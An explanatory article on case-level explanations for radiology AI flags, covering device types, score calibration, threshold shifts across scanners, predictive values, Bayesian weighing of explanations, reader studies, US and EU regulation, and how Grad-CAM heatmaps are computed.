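# Case-level explanations for AI flags in radiology

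## What an AI flag is and what the radiologist must decide

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, mammograms, CT scans and other medical images. Many now work with software that analyses the same images and flags any image, or place on it, that looks suspicious. The software is a neural network, a large mathematical function that its makers adjust using labelled images until its outputs come close to the labels. They don't write rules for recognising a tumour or a collapsed lung. In the United States such products need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

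An AI flag is advice, and the reader (the clinician who interprets the image, usually a radiologist) still decides whether it is right. A flag alone gives the reader little basis for that decision. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a pathology report that reads, in full, "Malignant, confidence: 94%". Developers have tried to add case-level explanations, which are information on why the system gave this output for this image. These include a score, a box or coloured heatmap on the image, similar cases from an archive, an altered copy of the image, and a reason in words. An explanation's usefulness to the reader depends largely on whether it looks different when the flag is right than when it is wrong. For example, a heatmap that looks equally convincing over a cancer and over a harmless shadow cannot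 help the reader tell them apart.

### From scanner to flag

In an invented example, a 62-year-old patient with a cough has a chest X-ray. The AI system marks a 9 mm spot in the right upper lobe, the top part of the right lung, and gives it a score of 0.82.

The X-ray machine produces a grid of pixels, each a number for brightness, and saves it as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. Hospital software then removes the patient's identifying details and sends a copy to the AI system, which may run on the premises or on a remote server. According to the FDA's (2026) clearance summary for qXR-Detect, a chest X-ray product from Qure.ai, the hospital's software then fetches the result and forwards it to the PACS, the archive and viewing system that radiologists use to read images. The marks appear there on a copy of the original image.

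Before the network receives the image, software usually resizes it and standardises its brightness values. Durak and colleagues point out that this affects the information available to the model. For example, on an image 42 cm and 3,000 pixels wide, the invented 9 mm spot is about 64 pixels across. If the software shrinks the image to 512 pixels wide, the spot is about 11 pixels across, and the network gets a much coarser version of its margin.

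qXR-Detect uses a convolutional network, which passes many small numerical filters across the image. Early filters typically respond strongly to edges and simple textures, and later layers combine these responses to detect larger patterns. To set the filter values, a training program runs a labelled image through the network, compares the output with the label, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over the whole collection. Qure.ai trained the network on about 2.5 million chest X-rays from the US, the EU, India, Vietnam and Brazil. Because no person chose the patterns that raise the output, no one can find the reason for a flag just by inspecting the finished network, which is why explanation methods are needed.

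The network outputs a number *z* for each type of finding or each candidate location. Developers commonly convert it to a score with the logistic function, *s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A *z* of about 1.52 gives the score of 0.82 in the invented case. Although the score lies between 0 and 1, it is a probability only if someone has calibrated it, which means checking it against how often the finding is actually present and correcting it to match.

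In the last step before display, the system compares the score with a threshold and raises a flag only if the score reaches it. With a threshold of 0.80 the spot is flagged, and with 0.85 it is not. A lower threshold catches more disease but produces more false flags, so setting it means choosing which error to tolerate. Some products offer several settings. The FDA's summary for a CT product from the company Aidoc lists four additional "operating points", or alternative thresholds. Aidoc's system took 45 seconds on average to fetch an exam, strip its identifiers, upload it, analyse it and send a notification.

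What the score measures depends on the labels. To test qXR-Detect, three annotators outlined suspicious regions on X-rays, and a scan counted as positive for a category if it had at least one outline. The makers of Transpara, a mammography product, trained it on biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue, according to the device summary republished by Innolitics, a firm that puts FDA documents online. A flag is correct by the annotators' standard if an expert would also have outlined the region, and by the biopsy standard if the region is a cancer. If the invented system learned from outlines, then 0.82 is evidence about whether an expert would have circled the spot, but only weak evidence about whether the patient has cancer.

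### What different systems show

Some flagging systems reorder the worklist (the queue of exams waiting for a radiologist), some mark a location, and some grade how suspicious a finding is. US regulation splits these jobs among four device types, listed in the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025): triage and notification software, medical image analyzers, diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer, and software that combines detection with diagnosis. A device's type limits what the radiologist may see on the screen.

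Triage software shows the radiologist the least. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), it "does not mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location". The FDA's *Product Classification* adds that it gives no information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". Aidoc's triage product (summary dated January 2026) checks CT scans of the body for eleven urgent conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and spleen injury, and raises a separate flag for each one it suspects. Each flag comes with a preview of a representative slice, which is compressed, grey and unannotated, and captioned "Not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". The scan stays in the normal reading queue whatever the result. Even without annotation, a single slice from a scan of several hundred does in practice narrow the radiologist's search a good deal.

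Medical image analyzers, also called computer-assisted detection or CADe, direct the radiologist's attention to suspicious regions of an image. One such product, qXR-Detect, draws bounding boxes around these regions (Imaging Technology News, 2026) and sorts each into one of six categories: lung, pleura (the lining around the lung), bone, the central chest including the heart, hardware such as tubes and implants, and other. On the invented X-ray, a product like this would draw a box around the spot and label it "lung". It would not identify the spot as a nodule or a cancer, and the regulation bars this type of device from recommending a diagnosis.

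Grading systems attach a degree of suspicion. In the pure form (computer-assisted diagnosis, or CADx), the reader picks out a lesion and the software scores it. In the combined type, the software also finds the lesion. The FDA (2026) cleared MammoScreen 5, a mammography product from the French company Therapixel, as a device of the combined type in June 2026. According to the indications for use reproduced by Innolitics, its output includes marks on the image, a lesion type for each mark (mass or asymmetry, distortion, or calcifications) and suspicion scores for each finding, each breast and the whole exam. In the previous version, according to the summary on Innolitics, the scores ran from one to ten, and the breast and exam scores followed the highest-scoring finding. Under that rule, a single false mark with a high score is enough to make a whole exam look highly suspicious.

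Scales differ between makers. MammoScreen (2025) groups its ten scores under five names, from "lowest suspicion" to "highest suspicion". Transpara scores each region from 1 to 100 and the exam from 1 to 10, or as low, intermediate or elevated. Its entry in AccessGUDID, the US government's device database, describes its scores as indicating the likelihood that cancer is present, but a region score of 70 does not mean that 70 in 100 such regions are malignant. There is also no reason to expect a 7 from one product to mean the same as a 7 from another.

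What a radiologist sees can depend more on the product category than on what the software could compute, so the law may be why a triage flag comes without reasons. Lunit, a Korean company, sells a triage product for chest X-rays in the US that reports on the X-ray as a whole and, according to the summary on Innolitics, is "not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image". Its European product, described in Sectra's *Lunit INSIGHT CXR*, provides heatmaps or contours for each lesion, an abnormality score, a worklist that radiologists can sort by that score, and a written summary.

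### What the reader has to settle

A radiologist who sees the box on the right upper lobe must first decide whether anything abnormal is there. A chest X-ray flattens the whole chest into one picture, so the place where the first rib meets its cartilage, or a blood vessel that points straight at the detector, can look like a small round lesion. Even a real nodule may not be what the flag implies, since it can be an early cancer or the scar of an infection that healed thirty years ago.

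The radiologist must then consider the patient's history. A 9 mm nodule is more worrying in a heavy smoker whose X-ray was clear two years ago than in a person whose X-rays have shown the same spot since 2010. A chest product that takes in a single X-ray has no access to the smoking history or the earlier films, although some products do use earlier images (MammoScreen 5 can take in previous mammograms). Finally, the radiologist must decide whether to recommend a comparison with old films, a CT scan, a repeat X-ray after some weeks, or nothing. US rules leave that decision with the clinician for every device type that offers a diagnosis.

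These questions matter for judging explanations because a flag can be wrong on any of them, and most explanations address only one. A box shows the location of the suspected finding, while a score reflects how strongly the image resembles the positive examples in the training data. Neither helps the radiologist decide whether an old scar in this patient warrants a CT scan, so it is a mistake to treat even a very precise box as an answer to that question.

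Radiologists sometimes cannot tell whether a flag is correct, however carefully they examine the image. Harrison.ai, a developer of radiology AI, petitioned the FDA to exempt these four device types from premarket review under certain conditions, arguing among other things that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes in a device by examining the images. The FDA refused in April 2026. Carey reports the agency's reasoning that, on a screening mammogram, a physician cannot definitively tell a true flag from a false one without a biopsy. For the invented chest X-ray, the equivalent test is a CT scan, which would show whether the spot is a nodule or a rib. If an image lacks the information needed to distinguish cancer from findings that resemble it, an explanation drawn from the same image cannot add that information. An explanation can still expose flags that rest on something visibly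 irrelevant.

### One flag and the whole system

System-level information covers facts that hold across cases, such as what data the system learned from, how often it errs and where it is known to fail. For all four device types, the US rules in the eCFR require labelling that states the patient population, the situations in which the device may underperform (poor image quality, certain subgroups of patients) and a summary of test results broken down by factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment. They do not require a reason for each flag, and neither does European law. Durak and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's individual right to an explanation of an automated decision does not extend to medical devices. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but this duty will apply to AI inside medical devices only from August 2028.

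In tests, qXR-Detect scored 0.95 for findings in the pleura and 0.879 for findings in bone, on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who knows these system-level results has reason to be somewhat more sceptical of the system's bone marks in general, but they give her no information about a particular box on the sixth rib. A case-level explanation is supposed to provide that information. The two kinds of information work best together, because a radiologist who knows a system's common errors knows what to look for in a single case.

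### Faithful and plausible explanations

Chest drains are the standard example of such a failure. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many training images labelled "pneumothorax" therefore also show a drain. Durak and colleagues cite evidence that networks have learned to rely on it. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease itself. A network that relies on it appears more accurate in testing than it is and fails on the patients who matter most, those with a new pneumothorax and no drain yet.

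Such a network might wrongly flag a patient whose lung has fully re-expanded but whose drain is still in place. If the heatmap highlights the drain, it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used, but implausible, because no radiologist would diagnose a pneumothorax from a tube. This mismatch helps the radiologist spot the error. If the heatmap instead highlights the edge of the lung, where a pneumothorax would show, even though the score came from the drain, it is plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues consider this combination more worrying because the heatmap looks the same on the screen as a faithful one.

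A reader needs more than a faithful explanation to judge whether a flag is correct. In the invented nodule example, the heatmap may sit on the 9 mm spot and the network may really have used that spot, but the spot may be the end of a rib. The explanation is then both faithful and plausible, but the flag is wrong because the network misclassified a shadow that a tired human might also mistake for a nodule. Faithful explanations can reveal errors that come from using irrelevant evidence, but when the network misjudges relevant evidence, the explanation looks just like one for a correct flag.

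### Relying too much and too little

Radiologists can rely on AI too much or too little. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when the reader of the invented X-ray reports a nodule because the box is there and the patient goes for an unnecessary CT scan. A missing flag can also mislead a reader who takes it as proof that the chest is normal. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. A radiologist who has dismissed twenty false boxes this week may dismiss the next one in a second, even if it marks a cancer.

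Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it independently, even when other available evidence conflicts with it. This tendency leads to over-reliance. Durak and colleagues warn that a persuasive heatmap may strengthen it. They also warn that presentation choices, such as the overlay's opacity or position on the screen, can change how clinicians respond, whether or not the output is accurate.

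Anchoring is a more general tendency for a first number or impression to influence later judgements. A referral note containing "?cancer" can cause it. With AI, it matters whether the reader sees the score before or after forming an opinion. A reader who has already assessed the right upper lobe can compare that assessment with a score of 0.82. If the reader sees the score first, they examine the spot with that figure in mind and may conclude "probably a nodule" when they would have concluded "probably a rib" unaided. qXR-Detect, MammoScreen and Transpara are all concurrent aids, available while the reader is still interpreting the image, so the software does not ensure that the reader forms an independent opinion first.

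None of this is easy to observe in an ordinary clinic. A radiologist who checks a correct flag carefully and one who accepts it without looking will write the same report. The difference between them becomes visible only when a flag is wrong, and only if a CT scan, a biopsy or the passage of time reveals the error.

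## The score and the error rates behind it

The score is the simplest case-level explanation. For the invented chest X-ray, a radiologist can safely read 0.82 as an 82% chance that the spot is a nodule only if the score is calibrated for patients like this one.

### Why 0.82 need not mean 82%

Training pushes the network's output towards 1 for images labelled positive and towards 0 for the rest. This doesn't ensure that 82 of every 100 images scoring 0.82 are positive. A large network's outputs can keep moving towards 0 and 1 long after it classifies every training image correctly. It then gives extreme scores to new images as well, including ones it gets wrong, which engineers call overconfidence.

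The probability a score represents also depends on how common disease was in the training images. Developers often train on collections with far more disease than a clinic sees, so that the network has enough examples of cancer to learn from. Suppose half of the training images showed a nodule, and a score of 0.82 meant an 82% chance of a nodule in that collection. The odds of a nodule at that score were 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. If only 1 in 100 of the clinic's patients has a nodule, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same image evidence then gives odds of 4.6 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

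Some products' scores are not meant as probabilities. iCAD (2023), which makes the mammography product ProFound AI, describes its scores as "relative scores" that represent the algorithm's confidence in a malignancy, but it shows them on a scale from 0% to 100%, so people will almost inevitably misread them as probabilities. Allix5, another mammography product, also gives a percentage, but its device summary on Innolitics defines the number as the expected share of women with similar mammograms who will have a breast cancer diagnosis within five years. Anyone with enough follow-up data can check that number, but there is no equivalent check for a relative score because it only ranks mammograms against one another.

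### Measuring and correcting calibration

To measure calibration, a tester collects images with known outcomes, sorts them into bins by score (0.0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and compares the average score in each bin with the share of images that really show the disease. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | observed shareᵦ − average scoreᵦ |

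Here *n*ᵦ is the number of images in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call this measure the most popular in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, but note that its result depends on where the tester draws the bins and that the measure is unreliable on small test sets.

A low ECE can also hide the errors that matter most to a radiologist. Suppose a system scores 1,000 screening mammograms. It gives 950 of them an average score of 0.01, and about 1% of these women have cancer, so the gap between the average score and the cancer rate is close to zero. It flags the other 50 with an average score of 0.80, but only five of these women have cancer, so the gap is 0.70. The ECE is about 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, which looks excellent even though the scores on the flagged images are far too high. A radiologist should therefore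 ask how well calibrated the scores are among flagged images.

The Brier score uses no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. A stated probability of 0.82 adds 0.18² ≈ 0.03 to the sum being averaged if the spot is a nodule and 0.82² ≈ 0.67 if it is a rib, so a lower Brier score is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also reflects how well the system separates sick from healthy patients. A system that gave every patient the same probability, equal to the prevalence, would have an ECE of zero even though it could not tell sick patients from healthy ones.

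The most common correction is temperature scaling. An engineer divides the raw output *z* by a constant *T* before converting it to a score, choosing the *T* that makes the scores best fit the outcomes on a separate set of images. With *T* = 2, the invented spot's *z* of 1.52 becomes 0.76, and its score falls from 0.82 to 0.68. The images stay in the same order, so the system becomes no better at telling nodules from ribs. Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in prevalence by itself, because a *z* of 0 still gives a score of 0.5 for any *T*. To adjust for a move from a collection where half the images are positive to a clinic with 1% prevalence, the engineer must also subtract about 4.6 from every *z*.

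An engineer fits any such correction to a particular set of images. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested how well their calibration held up under realistic changes. One task was to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays when the scanners, patients and prevalence all changed, and another was to grade breast density on mammograms from different scanners. For single models, the best remedy was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the images used to fit the correction. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images worked well. A plausible reason is that these photographs raise the fitted temperature, which pulls all scores towards the middle. But on several datasets, including the chest X-rays, the corrections that worked best under changed conditions made calibration worse on images like the original ones, so a hospital cannot assume that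 one correction will suit both its old scanner and its new one.

### When the scanner or the software changes

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of mammography machine. The median score, out of 100, was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. After adjustment for age, breast density, family history and other factors, the average score was still about ten points lower on Philips than on the other two. Among cancers that the programme's radiologists had detected, the median was 75 on Siemens and 28 on Philips. The programme and its radiologists did not know at first that a score of 28 was typical of a cancer on Philips machines but unremarkable on Siemens.

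The researchers then looked for the threshold that best balanced missed cancers against false flags. For all machines together it was 23, which flagged 23.5% of Siemens mammograms but only 5.0% of Philips ones and missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips machines. Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips reduced the overall share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more cancers. This gain may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. Performance on Philips machines was still poor. The researchers suspect that the training data included too few Philips images, but differences in image processing could also explain the poor performance.

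Software updates to the imaging equipment or to the AI system itself can shift the AI's scores, as a new machine can. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, found that a preset threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, against about 5% in practice. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography equipment then roughly tripled the recall rate. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026), an article on tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, reports that a new version of a Lunit product raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the system leaves unflagged) fell from 45.8% to 23.1%.

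Makers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't measure any of this. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system in the background at 12 London sites in 2023, with thresholds based on data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data, so the system still ranked mammograms very well, but a given score no longer had the same meaning. After about two weeks the team adjusted the thresholds, and the system's flag rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

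### How many flags are right

Even a stable and accurate system produces mostly false flags when the disease is rare. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of patients who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it wrongly flags 10% of patients who don't. If 1% of 10,000 patients have the disease, the system flags 90 of the 100 who have it and 990 of the 9,900 who don't. Of the 1,080 flags, 90 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

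At 20% prevalence, 2,000 of the 10,000 patients have the disease. The system correctly flags 1,800 of them and wrongly flags 800 of the 8,000 healthy patients, so about 69% of its flags are right. The general formula, with *p* for prevalence, is:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

A flag from the same software should therefore carry very different weight in a screening programme than in a clinic for patients with worrying symptoms. Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between the two settings, because disease in a symptomatic patient is often larger and easier to see. The 8% and 69% are also averages over all flags. If disease is more common at higher scores, a flag with a score of 0.99 is more likely to be right than one that barely reached the threshold.

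The Swiss figures show how low the positive predictive value can be in ordinary screening. At the common threshold of 23, the software flagged about 4,200 mammograms and caught 109 of the 130 cancers diagnosed at screening or within the following year, so about 2.6% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags was about 8% on Philips machines and 2.4% on Siemens machines. A radiologist who knew only the programme's average would therefore have trusted flags on Philips images too little.

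### When an explanation should change the reader's mind

A reader who knows that 8% of flags are right can work out what an explanation should add. Let *R* mean that the flag is right, *W* that it is wrong, and *E* that the reader sees a certain kind of explanation, such as a heatmap centred on the spot. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

P(*R* | *E*) = P(*E* | *R*) × P(*R*) / P(*E*)

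P(*W* | *E*) = P(*E* | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*E*)

The vertical bar means "given". Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes P(*E*) and leaves a simple rule:

P(*R* | *E*) / P(*W* | *E*) = [P(*R*) / P(*W*)] × [P(*E* | *R*) / P(*E* | *W*)]

The odds that a flag is right before seeing the explanation are called the prior odds. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing it, called the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the share of right flags that come with the explanation divided by the share of wrong flags that do. At 1% prevalence, there are 90 right flags for every 990 wrong ones, so the prior odds are 1 to 11. If the explanation appears with 90% of right flags and 60% of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the posterior odds are 1.5 to 11, a probability of about 12%. If it appears with 10% of wrong flags instead of 60%, the ratio is 9 and the probability is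 45%.

The table applies the rule to the 1,080 flags, of which 90 are right and 990 are wrong.

| Explanation appears with | Right flags showing it | Wrong flags showing it | Chance the flag is right if it appears | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of right flags, 90% of wrong flags | 81 | 891 | 8% | 8% |
| 90% of right flags, 60% of wrong flags | 81 | 594 | 12% | 2% |
| 90% of right flags, 10% of wrong flags | 81 | 99 | 45% | 1% |

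All three explanations appear with 90% of correct flags, so a radiologist who looked only at confirmed cancers would find them equally impressive. Their value depends on how often they also appear with false flags. A demonstration that shows heatmaps only on true cancers therefore doesn't let a buyer judge whether the heatmaps help.

Whether a change in probability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a radiologist recommends a CT scan when the chance of a real nodule is at least 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. In screening, at 1% prevalence, a flag alone gives odds of 1 to 11, so the explanation needs a ratio of at least 2.75 to reach that threshold. A ratio of 1.5 would leave the decision unchanged. Explanations in this setting are mainly useful for picking out the few flags worth pursuing. In a high-risk clinic, at 20% prevalence, the flag alone already gives a 69% chance, so the radiologist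 would recommend the scan even without a supportive explanation. An explanation is useful there for identifying false flags, but to change the decision, the evidence against a flag would have to be more than nine times as common with wrong flags as with right ones.

Treating an explanation as an independent second test misuses the formula. Suppose a developer reports that a heatmap shows a concentrated hot spot in 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. A radiologist might multiply the odds that a flag is right by 9 and conclude that a flag with a hot spot has a 45% chance of being right. That would be reasonable if the heatmap's errors were unrelated to the flag's, but both come from the same network. The 990 healthy patients with hot spots may be the same 990 whom the system wrongly flagged, because in each of them a misleading rib produced both the score and the hot spot. If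 every flag has a hot spot, the ratio among flags is 1 and the chance remains 8%.

The frequencies in the formula must therefore come from flagged images, not from all images. Similarly, when a score is displayed next to a flag, the flag already shows that the score reached the threshold, so only the distance above the threshold adds information. An older X-ray or a CT scan is much closer to independent evidence.

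### What displayed certainty does for readers

Radiologists ask for confidence levels, but few experiments have tested how a displayed number affects their decisions. One early study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), asked four radiologists to classify 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. All the lesions were in category 4 of BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, meaning they were suspicious enough for a biopsy. Biopsies had shown that 101 were benign and 99 malignant. The radiologists saw cropped images without clinical information in two sessions six weeks apart. They worked unaided in the first session. In the second, the researchers showed the images again, then added a heatmap, and then added the network's classification and its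 certainty as a percentage. The radiologists could change their answer after each addition.

Average accuracy was 75.0% unaided and 75.3% with the heatmap, a difference well within chance. Adding the classification and certainty raised it to 77.8%, 2.8 percentage points above unaided reading, which means each reader judged five or six more lesions correctly out of 200. When readers changed an answer based on the heatmap alone, 55% of the changes were wrong, compared with 37% otherwise. The radiologists reported that they revised their first decision when the certainty was 70–80% and the heatmap was plausible.

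The experiment does not show that the certainty figure caused the improvement. The figure always appeared with the network's classification, so the improvement may have come from the second opinion alone. The statistical evidence for the improvement was also weak (*p* = 0.045), and the same radiologists often disagreed with their own earlier answers when they read the images a second time. The heatmap always came first, and readers may have waited for the rest before changing their minds. Jungmann and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and that they never tested certainty without the heatmap. They also had not calibrated the certainty figures.

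The high share of cancers also made the network's advice more reliable than it might be elsewhere. The network detected 76% of the malignant lesions and correctly classified 70% of the benign ones. In this half-malignant set, about 71% of its "malignant" calls were right. If only a fifth of the lesions had been malignant, about 39% of those calls would have been right, but the readers could not have known this from the displayed certainty.

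*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a later study by Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), dealt with this problem by displaying a positive predictive value instead of a raw score. Twenty Dutch radiologists and trainees assessed lung nodules on seven CT scans, first unaided and then with AI. The researchers had rescaled the model's output to account for the share of nodules that were malignant. When the system classified a nodule as malignant, the screen showed a predictive value of 0.25 for low confidence, 0.30 for medium and 0.38 for high. Even a nodule labelled malignant with "high confidence" was therefore more likely to be benign, which a radiologist could not have guessed from the label's wording.

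With AI, the radiologists changed their estimate of malignancy in 32 of 140 assessments, usually upwards, and the number of correct follow-up recommendations rose from 94 to 100. Half of the radiologists also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as size and margin. Their trust in the system fell during the test, apparently because some noticed that nodules with similar features had different malignancy predictions. Ewals and colleagues suggest that these radiologists may have been right to trust it less, since the model may have been inconsistent. Both groups saw the confidence figures, so the study cannot isolate the effect of those figures. All seven patients had lung cancer, so the study also could not test whether the low predictive values would prevent unnecessary follow-up in healthy people.

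The certainty a system displays appears to have little effect on clinicians' own confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), a study of skin images, clinicians who could see the system's certainty rated their own confidence at 7.82 on average when that certainty was high and 7.69 when it was low. That difference is much too small to protect a reader from an uncertain flag. The ratings also measure how sure clinicians felt rather than how often they were right. Expertise may matter too, since Prinster and colleagues found that the effect of displayed confidence varied with the reader's experience of the task. None of this research shows that a confidence figure by itself reliably improves diagnosis.

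### Uncertainty and unfamiliar images

A score measures how strongly the output favours a finding, while an uncertainty estimate measures how much that score would vary if the network were slightly different. A deep ensemble estimates this variation by running several separately trained networks on the same image. Suppose five networks score the invented spot at 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84, and a spot on another image at 0.48, 0.70, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. Both averages are 0.82, but the wider spread on the second image is a reason to trust its score less. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation and uses only one network. The software runs the image many times, randomly switches off some units on each run, and measures how much the results differ.

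Durak and colleagues explain that both methods mainly estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, for example when a nodule and a rib end cast the same shadow. More training images can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but only a different examination, such as a CT scan, can resolve an ambiguity in the X-ray itself. Estimating aleatoric uncertainty usually requires a model designed to do so.

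Networks can agree and still be wrong. If all five learned from X-rays on which annotators had mistaken rib ends for nodules, they may all give the same wrong answer with almost no spread. But Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, both on familiar images and under changed conditions. Correcting each model before averaging worked best under changed conditions. Adding texture photographs, which had helped single models, often made ensembles worse.

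Software can also warn the reader that an image is unlike the training data, or "out of distribution", such as a child's chest X-ray sent to a system trained on adults, or an image from an unfamiliar scanner. The network represents each image internally as a long list of numbers. One approach measures the distance from the new image's list to those of known images, and a large distance suggests that the score deserves less trust. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that uses such distances to adjust the temperature for each image. It substantially improved calibration on mammograms from different scanners, had little effect on chest X-rays, and sometimes made calibration worse on microscope images of tissue.

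The odds formula also applies to warnings. If a warning appears with 10% of right flags and 40% of wrong ones, the ratio is 0.25, and an 8% chance that the flag is right falls to about 2%. A warning that appears equally often with right and wrong flags only slows the radiologist down. Durak and colleagues recommend sending highly uncertain cases for immediate expert review, but caution that a system cannot detect whether its uncertainty estimates still hold in a new setting. The absence of a warning is therefore weak reassurance, especially after a change of equipment.

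### Facts that give a score its meaning

To interpret a score of 0.82, a radiologist needs facts that no single image can supply. The first is the software's intended use, which determines whether the score refers to an outline that an expert would draw, a cancer on biopsy, or a diagnosis within five years. The population and prevalence in the maker's tests show how far the published error rates apply to the radiologist's own patients. The radiologist also needs to know the software version, scanner and threshold, because changing any of them can change what the same score means.

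A radiologist can use subgroup results and known failures to adjust further. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system somewhat overestimated risk in Asian women and in women aged 50–59, mainly at scores above the range they used for thresholds. *Beyond overall accuracy* reports that new versions of two tuberculosis products still performed poorly in people with a history of tuberculosis. A radiologist who knows this has reason to doubt a flag on an old tuberculosis scar, however high its score. But published research often omits such facts. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, found that several studies did not state which software version they had tested, and that none reported performance by ethnicity as a planned subgroup.

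In the United States, much of this information is mandatory. Federal labelling rules cover patient population, test results and situations where a device may underperform. They apply, for example, to a later version of iCAD's product, which the FDA cleared in November 2024 as combined detection and diagnosis software. Adding explanations does not exempt a product from FDA oversight. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but Durak and colleagues note that the exemption never covers software that analyses medical images.

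The FDA has also published guidance with its Canadian and British counterparts. Their 2021 principles for machine learning encourage makers to give users clear information about training data, performance in subgroups and monitoring after release. Their June 2024 transparency principles further emphasize telling users what they need to know to use a product safely, including its intended use, its limitations and, where appropriate, how the model works. Neither document is binding, but Durak and colleagues say both increasingly shape what makers submit to regulators.

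Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act set similar requirements. Under Article 13, a high-risk system's output must be interpretable, and its instructions must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. Article 14 requires that the system be designed for effective human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

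These duties do not yet apply because an amending law known as the Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Durak and colleagues, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

Neither the US labelling rules nor the two EU articles require makers to publish how often an explanation appears with correct flags and how often with incorrect ones. A hospital could estimate both rates from its own records by showing a radiologist past flags with known outcomes, hiding those outcomes, and asking whether each explanation looks convincing. In screening, this would take thousands of flags, because only a few in every hundred are correct.

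## How a heatmap is computed and what it can show

A radiologist cannot tell from a score of 0.82 whether the network responded to the spot in the right upper lobe or to something else on the X-ray. A heatmap is meant to show this by colouring the regions that contributed to the score. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, and tested it on everyday photographs.

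### Grad-CAM step by step

Each filter in a convolutional network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM normally uses the maps from the last convolutional layer, which often produces a thousand or more. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because it responds to complex patterns and still retains information about position, which later layers lose.

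The software then calculates a gradient for every cell of every map. This is the rate at which the raw output *z* would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over a whole map gives the map a single weight:

αₖ = (1 / *n*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*z* / ∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵏ is feature map number *k*, *i* and *j* are the row and column of a cell, and *n* is the number of cells. A positive weight means that the map's pattern generally pushes the score up, and a negative weight means that it pushes the score down. The software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

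heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × *A*ᵏ)

Finally, it enlarges the small grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image in colour.

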